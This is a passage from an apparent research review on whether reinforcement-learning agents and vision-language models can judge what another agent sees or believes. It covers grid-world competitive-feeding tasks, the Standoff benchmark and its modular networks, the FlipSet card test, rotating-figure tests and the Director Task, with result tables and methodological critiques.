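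*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post, describes a small experiment in which two agents each had to go through one of three corridors without colliding, and neither knew the other's goal. At the start, a probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor no better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.34. The score rose to 0.90 by the fifth step, but adding the probe's direction for a different corridor to the agent's memory did not change where the agent went. The probe may also have been picking up the partner's position, because after five steps on a 9 by 7 grid the partner could be close to its corridor. The post identifies another problem, which is that the two agents shared a single network, so an agent's knowledge of its partner's goal could come from having the same habits.

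*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) is closer to perspective-taking. It trained a prey agent to avoid a predator in a simulated environment, using only the prey's own partial view. Probes suggested that the prey's network encoded whether the predator could see it, although training did not directly target this information. A subordinate needs the same kind of information about food. Testing whether the prey used it would require changing the encoded information and checking whether the prey started or stopped hiding.

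### Controls for a sound test

None of these methods fully isolates the visibility judgement, so a convincing test would combine several. For competitive feeding on a grid, the following controls would address most of the problems above.

- Compare the agent with the best policy that ignores one of the relevant facts, and not just with guessing.
- Report seen and unseen food separately, along with balanced accuracy. Add trials with no dominant present, where the food is always safe. An agent that often fails to reach the food in these trials has a problem with movement.
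- Test the judgement alone with the same inputs, and hold back whole arrangements of the dominant and the food. Changing only the subordinate's starting cell does not make a new test.
- Give some agents the correct judgement as an input. The difference between their score and a perfect one shows how much the other demands cost.
- Vary memory separately, for example by keeping the dominant's position and facing direction in the input throughout the episode. If the agent improves, it had been forgetting them. Memory has complicated tests of children in the same way. Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective-Taking*, note that some versions of a classic task had children turn away from the scene or covered it up before they answered.
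- Block the dominant's view with a wall, and in other trials replace the dominant with an object that cannot see. Cole and colleagues argue that an effect that survives either change is not about what the other agent sees. An artificial agent would also need experience of walls in other situations first, or it would have no way of knowing that they block sight.
- Swap the dominant's facing direction for another real one after training, and do so at different moments. If a swap at the first step changes the agent's choice but a later one does not, the agent judged early and then relied on memory. Swapping avoids the unfamiliar input that zeros create.
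- Compare each probe with one on the raw input and one on an untrained network of the same design, using scenes that the agent's own choices did not select. Then change the activity along the probe's direction from "seen" to "unseen". If the network uses what the probe reads, the agent should now walk to food it would otherwise have avoided, while an equally large change in a random direction should leave its choice alone.

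## Testing agents on rivals with new gaps in what they have seen

Labash and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same starting arrangements, so the agents never had to deal with a new kind of rival. A harder test gives an agent a rival with a gap in its knowledge that no rival had during training. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, reviewed 21 tests of social reasoning from research on animals and children, and began rebuilding them as grid worlds. This work led to Standoff, a benchmark based on the three-stage experiment that Penn and Povinelli proposed for chimpanzees. Only the last stage includes rivals that have missed something.

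### One trial from start to finish

In Standoff, the subject and the rival wait on opposite sides of a row of five boxes. Two treats, one large and one small, appear one at a time and disappear into boxes. Up to two swaps may follow, each moving a treat to a different box. The treats are visible only briefly, when they arrive or move. During some of these events, an opaque wall blocks the rival's view of the boxes. The subject sees every event and whether the wall is up.

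Each agent then picks a box. The boxes are closer to the rival, so the rival gets the treat if both pick the same one. The rival follows a fixed program and goes to the box where it last saw the large treat. If it never saw the large treat, it goes to the box where it last saw the small one, and if it saw neither, it goes to a default box. It assumes nothing changes while the wall is up.

In 2024, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, in *Standoff*, described a difficult trial, which could run as follows if the boxes have the numbers 1 to 5:

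| Event | Rival's view | Large treat | Small treat | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large treat goes into a box | Blocked | Box 2 | Not yet placed | Nothing |
| The small treat goes into a box | Clear | Box 2 | Box 4 | The small treat is in box 4 |
| The two treats change places | Blocked | Box 4 | Box 2 | The small treat is in box 4 |

At the end, the rival does not know where the large treat is and is wrong about where the small one is. It goes to box 4 for the small treat and gets the large one by luck, so the subject should take the small treat from box 2.

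A subject that followed the rule "take the large treat if the rival has not seen it" would go to box 4 and get nothing. The same rule would work if the large treat had moved from box 2 to box 5 and the small one had stayed in box 4, because the rival would still go to box 4. To choose correctly in both trials, the subject has to predict where the rival will go, which depends on what the rival saw and when.

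Judging what the rival can see is easier here than in the task of Labash and colleagues. The wall blocks the rival's view of either all the boxes or none of them, so the subject only needs to notice whether the wall is up at each step and does not have to work out angles or lines of sight.

In the main experiments, the subject also stands still. A neural network receives five overhead pictures of the scene, one per time step, and picks one of the five boxes. This removes navigation, which had caused many of the errors in the earlier grid-world task. Agents that had to move had also made little progress in Standoff. Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, reported that standard reinforcement learning methods solved a preliminary navigation task, but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind.

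Even a subject that stands still has to remember where each treat went, because the boxes hide the treats for most of the trial. It also has to keep track of what the rival saw. Chimpanzees in the 2001 experiments had less to remember, because the subordinate could still see the fruit when it chose.

### How the trials vary

Experiments with chimpanzees usually compare a handful of conditions. Standoff instead generates every sequence of events that its rules allow, using ten attributes:

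- Three attributes are counts: how many of the two placements the rival sees, how many swaps take place, and how many of those swaps the rival sees.
- Three attributes switch special cases on or off. The first swap can exchange the two treats, the second treat can arrive late and go into the box that the first has just left, and the second swap can go to the box that the first swap emptied.
- Four attributes set the order: which treat appears first, which treat moves first, and which placement or swap the rival misses if it misses only one of two.

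The three counts allow 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18 combinations, because the rival can see anything from none to all of the swaps. Adding the special cases gives 66 tasks, and counting different orders of events separately gives 296 sequences. Michelson and colleagues then varied how long each event lasts and which boxes it involves, producing 47,040 trials.

They sorted these trials into 18 groups by what the rival knows and whether it is present. The rival can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each treat, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 states of knowledge. They sorted trials without a rival by what a rival would have known if it had been there. Each group has 2,613 trials on average.

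If no rival is present, the subject should always take the large treat. If there is a rival, the best choice follows from the rival's program:

| Rival's belief about the large treat | Rival's belief about the small treat | Where the rival goes | Best choice for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any | To the large treat | Small treat |
| False | Any | Where it last saw the large treat | Large treat |
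| None | True | To the small treat | Large treat |
| None | False | Where it last saw the small treat | Large treat, unless the rival picks its box by luck |
| None | None | To the default box | Large treat, unless it is in the default box |

In the fourth row, which includes the worked example, the rival finds the best treat by luck in 34.5% of trials, compared with 20% or less in every other group.

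A rival's belief can also be true by luck. Suppose the rival sees a treat go into box 3, and then a wall blocks its view while the treat moves to box 5 and back. The rival is right that the treat is in box 3, but it missed both moves. Standoff groups such rivals with those that saw the treat's last move. Michelson and colleagues plan to separate the two groups, because children find beliefs that are true by luck hard in a different way from false beliefs.

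With a single rival, the subject only has to label each event as seen or unseen. In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues therefore also proposed versions with several rivals that have seen different events. Only one of the rivals competes, and a subject that assumed all rivals share the same knowledge would fail. The proposal resembles the chimpanzee experiment in which a different dominant took over after the food was in place. The 2024 experiments used one rival.

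### From familiar rivals to unfamiliar ones

Michelson and colleagues trained a convolutional LSTM, which has no special parts for modelling other agents. They gave it the correct box for every training trial and averaged results over three networks for each training set.

The networks reached at least 97% accuracy on the groups they had trained on, even when the training set contained every group. So a small network can handle all the situations in Standoff if it trains on them. But each network trained on 5,000 batches of 256 trials, or 1.28 million in all. For a network trained on a single group of average size, each trial would have come up about 490 times, so the network could have memorised many of the answers.

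Tests on other groups were more informative. Networks generally did well when the new group had the same best choice as the groups in training, and badly otherwise. For example, a network trained only without a rival learns to take the large treat. This is also the right choice against a rival with a false belief about the large treat, so the network can score well while ignoring the rival.

One training set closely followed Penn and Povinelli's first two stages. It contained all the trials without a rival, plus those in which a rival knew where both treats were. Networks trained on it did not transfer well to any group of rivals that were uninformed or misinformed about either treat. These training trials fit the rule "take the large treat when alone and the small treat when a rival is present" as well as they fit any rule about what the rival knows. The first rule fails against most rivals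 that do not know where the large treat is.

This failure is good evidence that the networks had not learned to track what a rival knows, but weaker evidence that they could not learn it. In training, no rival had ever gone to the wrong box because of something it missed, so nothing in training connected the wall with the rival's behaviour. Michelson and colleagues point out that competitive feeding assumes an animal understands hidden objects, gaze and social rank before the experiment begins. Their networks began with none of this. The test is also partly arbitrary, because even a subject with a perfect understanding of sight would have to learn from experience which box an entirely uninformed rival picks by default.

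Michelson and colleagues also trained networks on one group at a time, and most networks trained on a group without a rival did badly on other groups without a rival. The correct answer in all of these groups is the box with the large treat, but the groups differ in which events take place and when the wall is up. These networks had apparently not learned a general way to follow a treat from box to box, so errors with a new rival may come partly from losing track of the treats.

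One group without a rival was an exception. Networks trained on it transferred unusually well, even to some groups with a rival, although it has only 1,740 trials. Its trials correspond to those in which a rival has no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one. They contain more swaps than average, which may have forced the networks to learn to follow the treats. But networks trained on the matching group with a rival, which has the same swaps, transferred quite differently, and Michelson and colleagues could not explain why.

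They also tested whether the networks shared a difficulty seen in chimpanzees. In the third experiment of Hare and colleagues, subordinates showed no reliable preference when the dominant knew about only one of two pieces of food. If the networks had a similar difficulty, those trained on rivals with mixed knowledge should have done well with rivals that knew equally much about both treats, and transfer in the other direction should have been worse. The results did not fit this prediction. Transfer from equal to mixed knowledge was 10.2% more accurate on average than transfer from mixed to equal, but the difference varied greatly between pairs of groups, with a standard deviation of 21.3%.

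The networks trained with informed rivals failed to transfer to either ignorant rivals or rivals with false beliefs, so they did not show the difference between the two that has been reported in chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested chimpanzees and children on both ignorance and false belief in the same competitive game. They concluded that chimpanzees understand others' knowledge and ignorance but not their false beliefs.

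*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that other networks can go beyond the beliefs they trained on. After learning to answer questions about what one character believes, the networks could also answer questions about what one character believes about another's belief. However, the scene stayed the same and only the question changed, whereas Standoff tests agents on new events.

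### Replacing one module at a time

A network that turns pictures directly into a choice of box gives little indication of which part of the task it has failed to learn. In 2025, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, divided the task into modules, each of which does one part and passes on the result. Most of the modules come in pairs:

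| Module | Subject's version | Rival's version |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Finds the treats at each time step | Does the same in the simulation of the rival |
| Vision | Determines when the subject can see | Determines when the wall blocks the rival's view |
| Belief | Works out where the treats are at the end | Works out where the rival thinks they are |
| Decision | Picks a box, given the rival's predicted choice | Predicts which box the rival will pick |

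Another module detects whether a rival is present. Each module has two forms, a rule written by hand and a small neural network.

The hand-written belief rule gives an observation at time step *t* a weight of *e*^(2*t*), so each step counts about 7.4 times as much as the one before. Suppose a treat appears in box 3 at step 1 and in box 5 at step 4. The later observation weighs *e*⁶, or about 403, times as much as the earlier one, so the rule assigns almost all of the belief to box 5. If the wall blocks the rival's view at step 4, the rival has only the first observation, and the rule gives it a false belief that the treat is in box 3.

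The system chose correctly in every trial when all its modules were hand-written, so any errors after a change to one module must come from that change. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) similarly separates inference from use in language models. It found that GPT-5.4 made better choices in a game when it was told what its opponent actually believed than when it had to infer this.

Michelson and colleagues used four sets of test trials. Solo trials have no rival, and informed trials have a rival that knows where both treats are. In simple trials, the rival sees no swaps and has never seen the large treat. It either knows where the small treat is or has never seen that one either. Complex trials cover every other state of knowledge, including all false beliefs.

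They began by replacing one module at a time with random output. When the subject's own decision was random, it chose correctly 20% of the time, which is the chance rate with five boxes. Random output from the module that finds the treats, or from the subject's own belief module, reduced performance to or near that level. Random output from the rival's vision, belief or decision module didn't affect performance in solo trials but caused errors whenever a rival was present. In complex trials, random predictions of the rival's vision reduced performance the most. These results show that this design needs all its modules, but other designs might solve the task without them.

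### Learning what the rival can see

Michelson and colleagues next replaced individual modules with neural networks and trained them on a growing range of trials, from solo trials alone to all four sets. The only training signal was the correct box, and no module received labels for what the rival saw or believed. The hand-written rules were all differentiable, meaning the training program could calculate how a small change in any module's output would affect the final choice and adjust the module accordingly.

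The modules for the subject's own perception worked in all the test sets, even after training on solo trials alone. The module that detects a rival could be learned once training included rivals. After training that also included simple trials, the rival's treat and belief modules worked in complex trials too. The rival's vision module transferred worst. After training on the simpler sets, the system containing it chose correctly in only 40 to 52% of complex trials.

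This is well above the 20% expected from picking a box at random, but the module should be compared with a baseline of 50%. The subject's own modules still followed their hand-written rules, so it knew where both treats were and always chose one of them, and a random choice between the two would have been right half the time. The learned module was therefore of little or no use in complex trials.

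A score below 50% suggests a bias. If the vision module always reported that the rival could see, the subject would expect the rival to go to the large treat, and would itself always take the small one. Most complex trials come from six of the nine states of knowledge. In two of these states the small treat is always the best choice, in three it never is, and in one it is best in 34.5% of trials. If the six groups were equally large, always taking the small treat would be right in

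(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.345) / 6 ≈ 39%

of trials, close to the lowest score that Michelson and colleagues report.

Solo and informed trials do not correct this bias. In solo trials, the module's output makes no difference. In informed trials, the rival goes to the large treat, just as it would if it had seen every event, so a module that always outputs a clear view always leads to the right choice. Simple trials do reward taking the wall into account, and they improved the rival's belief module, but the vision module did not learn enough from them to handle complex trials.

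The rival's vision module may have done poorly on complex trials partly because it was hard to train, and not only because it failed to generalise from limited experience. Even when training covered all four sets, no version of this module fully learned them all, while almost every other module reached an accuracy above 98%.

The design may also have made training harder. Some of the rules use a very steep sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the steepness of 90 that Michelson and colleagues report multiplies the input, the slope is 22.5 at the centre of the curve but only about 0.01 when the input is 0.1 away. On the flat parts, a small change in a module's output barely affects the final choice, so training gets little information about how to adjust the module. Michelson and colleagues found that gentler curves helped the early perceptual modules learn but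 limited the whole system's accuracy.

They conclude that modules for the subject generalise better than those for the rival, and that working out what another agent sees is a core difficulty in theory of mind. One exception is the subject's own belief module, which reached only 88% even though solo trials contain the same patterns of swaps as the later tests. The reported scores come from the best three of 20 training runs, chosen by their performance on held-out training data, so a typical run may have done worse.

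### Reusing the subject's own modules for the rival

One possible way to close this gap comes from simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. As *Think Twice* (2023) summarises it, a person first takes the other's perspective and then reasons from it as they would from their own. If a network can do the same, an agent could learn to form beliefs from its own experience and apply that skill to a rival.

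Michelson and colleagues tested this by making the subject's and rival's versions of a module use the same parameters, or adjustable numbers. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Networks | What training uses |
|---|---|---|
| Split | One for the subject and another for the rival | Each network's own role |
| Shared | The same network in both roles | Both roles |
| Detached | The same network in both roles | Only the subject's role |

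They expected sharing to help, but they also recognized that a belief module trained only in the subject's role has no examples of what to believe after an unseen move, because the subject sees every event.

To provide such examples, they hid random time steps from the subject during training. The probability of hiding a step rose from zero to 50% over the first half of training. For each trial, the subject formed five beliefs from five differently masked versions of the events, and an additional module combined these into one. The hand-written version of this module gave more weight to beliefs that were more certain. The subject's view was complete again at test time.

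Sharing did not reliably improve performance on new kinds of trial. For the treat and belief modules, neither the shared nor the detached arrangement did better than split networks. For the decision modules, and for all the modules together, sharing helped only slightly. Hiding time steps improved the shared treat module but did not consistently help the others, and it sometimes stopped networks from fully learning their training trials. No arrangement consistently did well in complex trials.

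Sharing a belief module might not have been enough for two reasons. First, the module can give the right answer for a rival only if it receives the right account of what the rival saw. In simulation theory, providing that account is the perspective-taking step, and sharing the module helps only with the reasoning that follows. Second, the rival's belief module had transferred well on its own after training on simple trials, so there was less to gain from sharing the subject's version, which was imperfect.

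Hiding random time steps teaches the subject what it is like to miss an event, but it also leaves out any visible cause for missing it. The subject never stands behind a wall and finds that it cannot see the boxes, so nothing in its own experience connects walls with not seeing. The goggles test given to chimpanzees depends on this connection. Michelson and colleagues left that test out of Standoff because it would require views from the agent's own position and memory that lasts across sessions.

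The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether simulation theory is true of people. It tested a few ways of reusing parameters in small networks that learned from correct choices, whereas children learn about others through years of social interaction, a difference Michelson and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only feed-forward modules, which process all their input in one pass, and expect recurrent networks or transformers to be better suited to sequences of events. Only the final choice counted in training, so the modules were not directly trained to represent what the rival believed earlier.

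A more direct training signal might help. ToMnet learned from the actions of the agents it observed, while the modules in Standoff learned only from the subject's correct choice. Michelson and colleagues chose this restriction to test learning from first-person experience. They suggest that training modules to predict the rival's observed behaviour would be closer to theory theory, the view that children understand other minds by forming and testing theories about them.

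Results from another food-gathering game suggest that the signal can matter a great deal. Petran and Edelkamp first trained their module for predicting a rival's destination together with the rest of the agent. The module had its own labels, but its early predictions were close to noise, so the agent learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again. They solved this by first training the module on recorded games between scripted agents. The rival's vision module in Standoff had neither this pretraining nor its own labels. However, Michelson and colleagues caution that a module might still fail in new situations even if it were given the rival's past beliefs directly.

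## Asking vision-language models what another person sees, 2024 to 2026

The agents in Standoff and the other grid worlds trained on the task, often for millions of steps. Vision-language models are neural networks trained on large collections of images and text. Given a picture and a question, they output a written answer. Researchers who test them for perspective-taking usually don't train them on the task. They show the model a picture of a person and an object and ask what the person sees.

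Asking a model about a picture removes navigation from the test and most of the demand on memory, because the picture stays in the model's input while it answers. But it adds other auxiliary demands. The model has to recognise the objects, work out from a flat picture which way the person is facing, and interpret the question as the researchers meant it. As in the chimpanzee experiments, the researchers also rarely know what the model learned beforehand. For example, its training text probably mentions that a 6 looks like a 9 upside down.

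### The first picture tests

Several early tests adapted Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which children describe how a scene of three mountains looks from different positions. One of them was the 3D-PC benchmark, which Drew Linsley and colleagues built in 2024. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) reports that neural networks tested on it could judge depth and the order of objects but failed badly at both levels of perspective-taking. Also in 2024, Qingying Gao and colleagues tested Level 2 with arrangements of real objects. Gracjan Góral and colleagues adapted the dot task, a Level 1 test for adults, and found that GPT-4o and older models did poorly, especially on questions about where an object was in relation to the person.

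A model can fail such a test by answering as if everyone shared the camera's view, or by recognizing that the other person's view is different but failing to work out what it looks like. These failures are hard to tell apart in a complex three-dimensional scene, so *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a few printed characters instead.

### A card seen from the far side

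The FlipSet benchmark uses photographs of a white card with a short string on it, such as "81" or "nod". The camera faces the card, and a plush monkey sits on the other side. The model chooses one of four answers to the question "What does the monkey see on the card?" The correct answer is the string rotated 180 degrees, so "81" becomes "18" and "nod" becomes "pou". Each of the 28 strings appears with its answers in 12 different orders, which makes 336 questions.

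Wang and colleagues tested 103 models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters:

| Type of answer | Example when the card shows 81 | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 8.96% |
| The camera's view | 81 | 75.88% |
| Similar in shape to the correct answer | 78 | 8.29% |
| Unrelated | 87 | 5.30% |
| Invalid or empty | None | 1.57% |

Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, but 91.3% of the models scored below that, and the median score was 5.36%. Scores this low mean that the models consistently chose a wrong answer, which the table shows was usually the camera's view. The 75.88% reported for the camera's view must be its share of all answers, because the five shares add up to 100%, although the paper's abstract describes it as about three quarters of the errors. Its share of the errors is about 83% (75.88 / 91.04).

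The preference for the camera's view varied widely between model families. The five InternLM models gave the camera's view 97% of the time on average, and the three Qwen models 54%. The best score was 33.9%, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in early 2025. The listed families do not include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

The scene may also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back, but the answer key fits a card lying flat between the camera and the monkey, which would turn the "q" 180 degrees into a "b". If the card were upright and opaque, the monkey would see only its blank back. If it were upright and see-through, the monkey would see the "q" mirrored, as a "p". DeepSeek-VL-7B answered "p", explaining that the monkey was looking from the opposite side. This was counted as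 an error, though it would be right for a see-through card.

This cannot explain most of the errors, because the camera's view would be right only if the card had the same print on both sides. But asking what number a person sees can also be read as asking which number is on the card. Another model, deepseek-vl2, seems to have read it this way, replying that the monkey was looking at the back but "the number doesn't change". Wang and colleagues report no human scores on FlipSet, so it is unclear how often people would read the scene or the question differently.

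They also write that step-by-step reasoning often makes the bias worse. They support this with a few quoted examples but do not compare scores with and without reasoning.

### What the control tasks isolate

Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two more tasks with the same pictures. One tested whether the model recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, and the other asked it to rotate the string without taking anyone's perspective. The models averaged 90.4% on recognising the difference, 26.1% on rotation and 10.3% on the original question, which requires both skills.

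If the combined task requires both abilities and they work independently, a model's score on it should be about the product of its scores on the other two tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognising the difference and 50.5% on rotation, which predicts 50.5% on the combined task, but it scored 33.9%. Of the 24 models, 22 scored below their predicted value, typically by about half. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the component abilities but cannot combine them.

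However, the rotation scores include lucky guesses. Suppose a model can rotate a fraction *a* of the strings and guesses evenly among four answers for the rest. Then

rotation score = *a* + (1 − *a*)/4

and so

*a* = (rotation score − 0.25) / 0.75

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, *a* is (0.505 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.34. If the model chose the camera's view whenever it could not rotate the string, it would score 34% on the combined task, which is almost exactly its actual score. For InternVL2.5-38B, the same calculation predicts 35%. The model scored 31%, about 12% below the prediction, whereas the original method gave a shortfall of 40%. For the average model, *a* is only about 0.015, so it had hardly any rotation ability to combine with another skill.

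The correction depends on how models fail at rotation. If they often left the string unchanged instead of guessing, fewer of their correct answers were luck and *a* is higher than this estimate. A breakdown of the rotation errors would show whether they did, but Wang and colleagues give one only for the main test. Without it, most of the evidence that models fail to combine abilities could equally be explained by their barely being able to rotate strings.

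The 90.4% is also less informative than it looks. The control used the same pictures, and the monkey's view differs from the camera's in all of them, so the right answer was presumably always the same. A model that always said the views differ would then get a perfect score. Adding cards that look the same from both sides would prevent that.

Across the 24 models, scores on the combined task correlated with rotation scores (r = 0.75) but not with scores on recognising the difference (r = 0.01). The correlation with rotation fits the idea that rotation ability limits performance on the combined task, although generally stronger models might do better at both. The lack of correlation with recognising the difference is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent, because many models scored close to 100% on recognising the difference, which left little variation in those scores.

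In the rotation task, the model is told to rotate the string, but in the question about the monkey it must work out that rotation is needed. A fourth task could ask about the monkey and state that the monkey sees the string upside down. If scores rose to the level of the rotation task, the models' difficulty would be in choosing the right operation, but if they stayed low, mentioning the monkey would itself be interfering with the rotation.

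### A person who can face any direction

FlipSet has only one angle between the two views. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the angle from 0 to 359 degrees. Their Rotating Figure Task shows a room from above, with a person in the centre and a number or letter on the floor. At 0 degrees the person and the viewer have the same orientation, and at 180 degrees they have opposite orientations. In pilot tests, models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow to show it.

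The Level 1 question was whether the person could see the symbol. The symbol was either in front of the person, inside a 60-degree field of view, or in the mirrored position behind. Nothing blocked the view, so directional orienting was enough to answer correctly, as in the grid-world task of Labash and colleagues. The Level 2 question was which number or letter the person saw. In that test, the symbol was always in view and roughly the right way up for the person.

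Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models released between May 2024 and April 2025. Two of them, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the angle between the two views.

| Level | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 78 |
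| 1 | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| 1 | o3 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| 2 | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| 2 | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| 2 | o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |

At Level 1, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, o4-mini, was almost perfect when the two views were closely aligned or nearly opposite, but made more mistakes when the person faced sideways, especially to the right. The scores for o3 hardly changed with the angle. They may understate how well it judged visibility, because its replies often matched none of the allowed answers.

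At Level 2, GPT-4o-mini behaved much like the models in FlipSet. It did well when the person's view matched its own, and almost always failed when the views were opposite. GPT-4o did badly even when the views matched and it only had to read the symbol, although it had named 91% of symbols correctly in a control task. Every question came with an instruction to pay attention to whether a number looked like a 6 or a 9 from different angles. This instruction might have led GPT-4o to turn symbols that did not need turning.

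Both reasoning models did best when the views were closely aligned or nearly opposite. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the models used a shortcut, such as turning the symbol upside down when the person faces the other way. That rule doesn't help at 90 degrees, because the symbol lies on its side in the picture and whether the person sees a 6 or a 9 depends on which side they are looking from. Adults, by contrast, are accurate at all angles but take longer as the angle increases, as if they were mentally turning themselves or the scene.

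Some of the errors at sideways angles may come from misreading which way the person faces. When asked for the colour of the wall in front of the person, o3 answered correctly only about 80% of the time, even excluding cases where the person faced a corner. But its Level 2 scores at those angles were 33 to 37%, far lower than they should have been if this were its only problem.

Prunty and colleagues also asked whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. GPT-4o's accuracy on this question fell from 78% when the views were closely aligned to 19% when they were nearly opposite. Guessing would give 50%, so it must mostly have reported the left side of the picture as the person's left. Its accuracy on what the symbol looked like rose from 31% to 54% over the same range, so it does not seem to have had one general method for taking the person's view.

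In the hardest test, the model saw two symbols and had to name the one on the person's left or right as it looked to that person. When the person's view was nearly opposite the model's, o3 scored 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At those angles, it scored 72% when tested only on appearance and 66% when tested only on side, which would give 48% on the combined task if the two steps succeeded independently. Having to keep two symbols apart may account for some of the difference.

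#### "My point of view" and "your point of view"

The same researchers tested the effect of wording with a grid of objects that a director views from the far side. The director asks for an item, such as the leftmost book, "from my point of view" or "from your point of view". When no hidden object could be confused with the target, the models averaged 28% on requests that used left or right from the director's point of view and at least 84% in every other condition.

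Changing "your" to "my" also changes which item is correct, so this drop mainly reflects a failure to reverse left and right. When the director asked for the topmost or bottommost item, the phrase did not affect the correct answer, and accuracy stayed high with either wording. GPT-4o did worse with left and right whichever phrase the director used, while o3 stayed above 96% throughout.

### People who turn the number instead

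Even a correct Level 2 answer does not show that the model worked out how the scene looks to someone else, because it could have turned the string upside down without considering the monkey's view. People sometimes do this too, as Samuel, Eacott and Cole (2022) found in *Visual perspective taking without visual perspective taking*. They showed adults a photograph of a woman looking at a number on the floor, which was the other way up for her, and asked what number she saw.

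The important trial used the number 69, which looks the same upside down. People will answer "69" whether they take the woman's view or report their own. But someone who flips each digit in turn, changing the 6 to a 9 and the 9 to a 6, will answer "96", which nobody sees. Samuel and colleagues call this a stimulus-centred strategy, whereas an agent-centred strategy considers how the number looks to the woman.

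In three experiments, participants saw the photograph for three seconds and answered after it had disappeared. Between 12 and 21% answered "96". At least that share used a stimulus-centred strategy, and possibly more, because anyone who turned the whole number correctly would have answered "69". In a fourth experiment, the photograph stayed on the screen with no time limit, and only 1 of the 74 participants answered "96".

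The fourth experiment is closer to the tests of vision-language models because participants, like the models, could see the picture while they answered. They also made fewer egocentric errors. When the number was a single 6, which the woman saw as a 9, 16% of participants reported their own view, compared with 42% in the first experiment. The models in FlipSet gave the camera's view far more often, but they chose from a list that always included it, while the participants typed their answers.

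One answer quoted in FlipSet contains the same kind of error as "96". When the card showed "nod", OpenFlamingo-9B reasoned that the "n" becomes a "u", the "o" stays the same and the "d" becomes a "p", and it answered "uop". It turned each letter but kept the original order. Cards showing 69 would identify models that flip one character at a time, but no card could show whether a model that answers correctly has considered the monkey's view, because turning the whole string gives the same answer.

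This also affects how to interpret the rotation control. Wang and colleagues treat rotation as one component of Level 2 perspective-taking, along with recognizing that another person's view differs. But some people, and perhaps some models, may do the task solely by rotating the stimulus.

### Models released in 2026

The Level 2 scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not show what models from late 2026 can do. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models, mostly on questions closer to Level 1.

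Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, used computer-drawn scenes of a table with three or four numbered blocks. A director faces the viewer from the far side, and an opaque partition hides one block from the director. The model had to list exactly the blocks that the director could see. Each model answered 800 times, five times for each of 160 scenes:

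| Model | Correct lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 65% |

Because the partition can hide a block that is in front of the director, the models had to check lines of sight as well as which way the director was facing. Most did so reliably, though several then chose the hidden block when told to move the largest one. The prompt stated that the director sees a block only if nothing stands in between, so the test measures whether a model can apply this rule to a picture, not whether it would think of the rule itself.

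Real photographs and videos are much harder. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 questions that require imagining a scene from another position. Depending on the amount of reasoning used, GPT-6 Astra answered 30 to 46% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 40 to 46%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38 to 48%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best with the least reasoning, though by only three questions. People scored 93.1% on the whole benchmark, which also covers other abilities.

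One question was whether a diver could see a black fish above some coral. The diver was swimming to the right, and the fish was behind the diver, to the left. GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that the fish was in front of the diver, with a clear line of sight between them.

The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 5, to sort the failures of 24 models by cause. For this group of questions, it attributed 28% of failures to misreading which way something faced, 19% to treating things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space, 23% to misjudging lines of sight, and 9% to converting to the wrong viewpoint. These shares are rough because Claude Opus 5 was given the questions and answers but not the pictures. They suggest that nearly half of the failures came from misreading the scene, before the model had to work out anyone's view. The scores are also not a pure measure of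 Level 1, because some questions go beyond visibility and ask whether a person could reach something or which way they would face after turning.

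## From saying what a partner sees to acting on it

A model that correctly lists the blocks a director can see may still pick the wrong one when the director asks for "the largest block". Besides judging which blocks the director can see, the model has to use those judgements to work out which block the director means. Psychologists use the Director Task to study this step in people.

### The Director Task in people

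Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, placed a stand with 16 slots between two people. One, the director, was an assistant who followed a script and told the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles, but the director could not see the smallest. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

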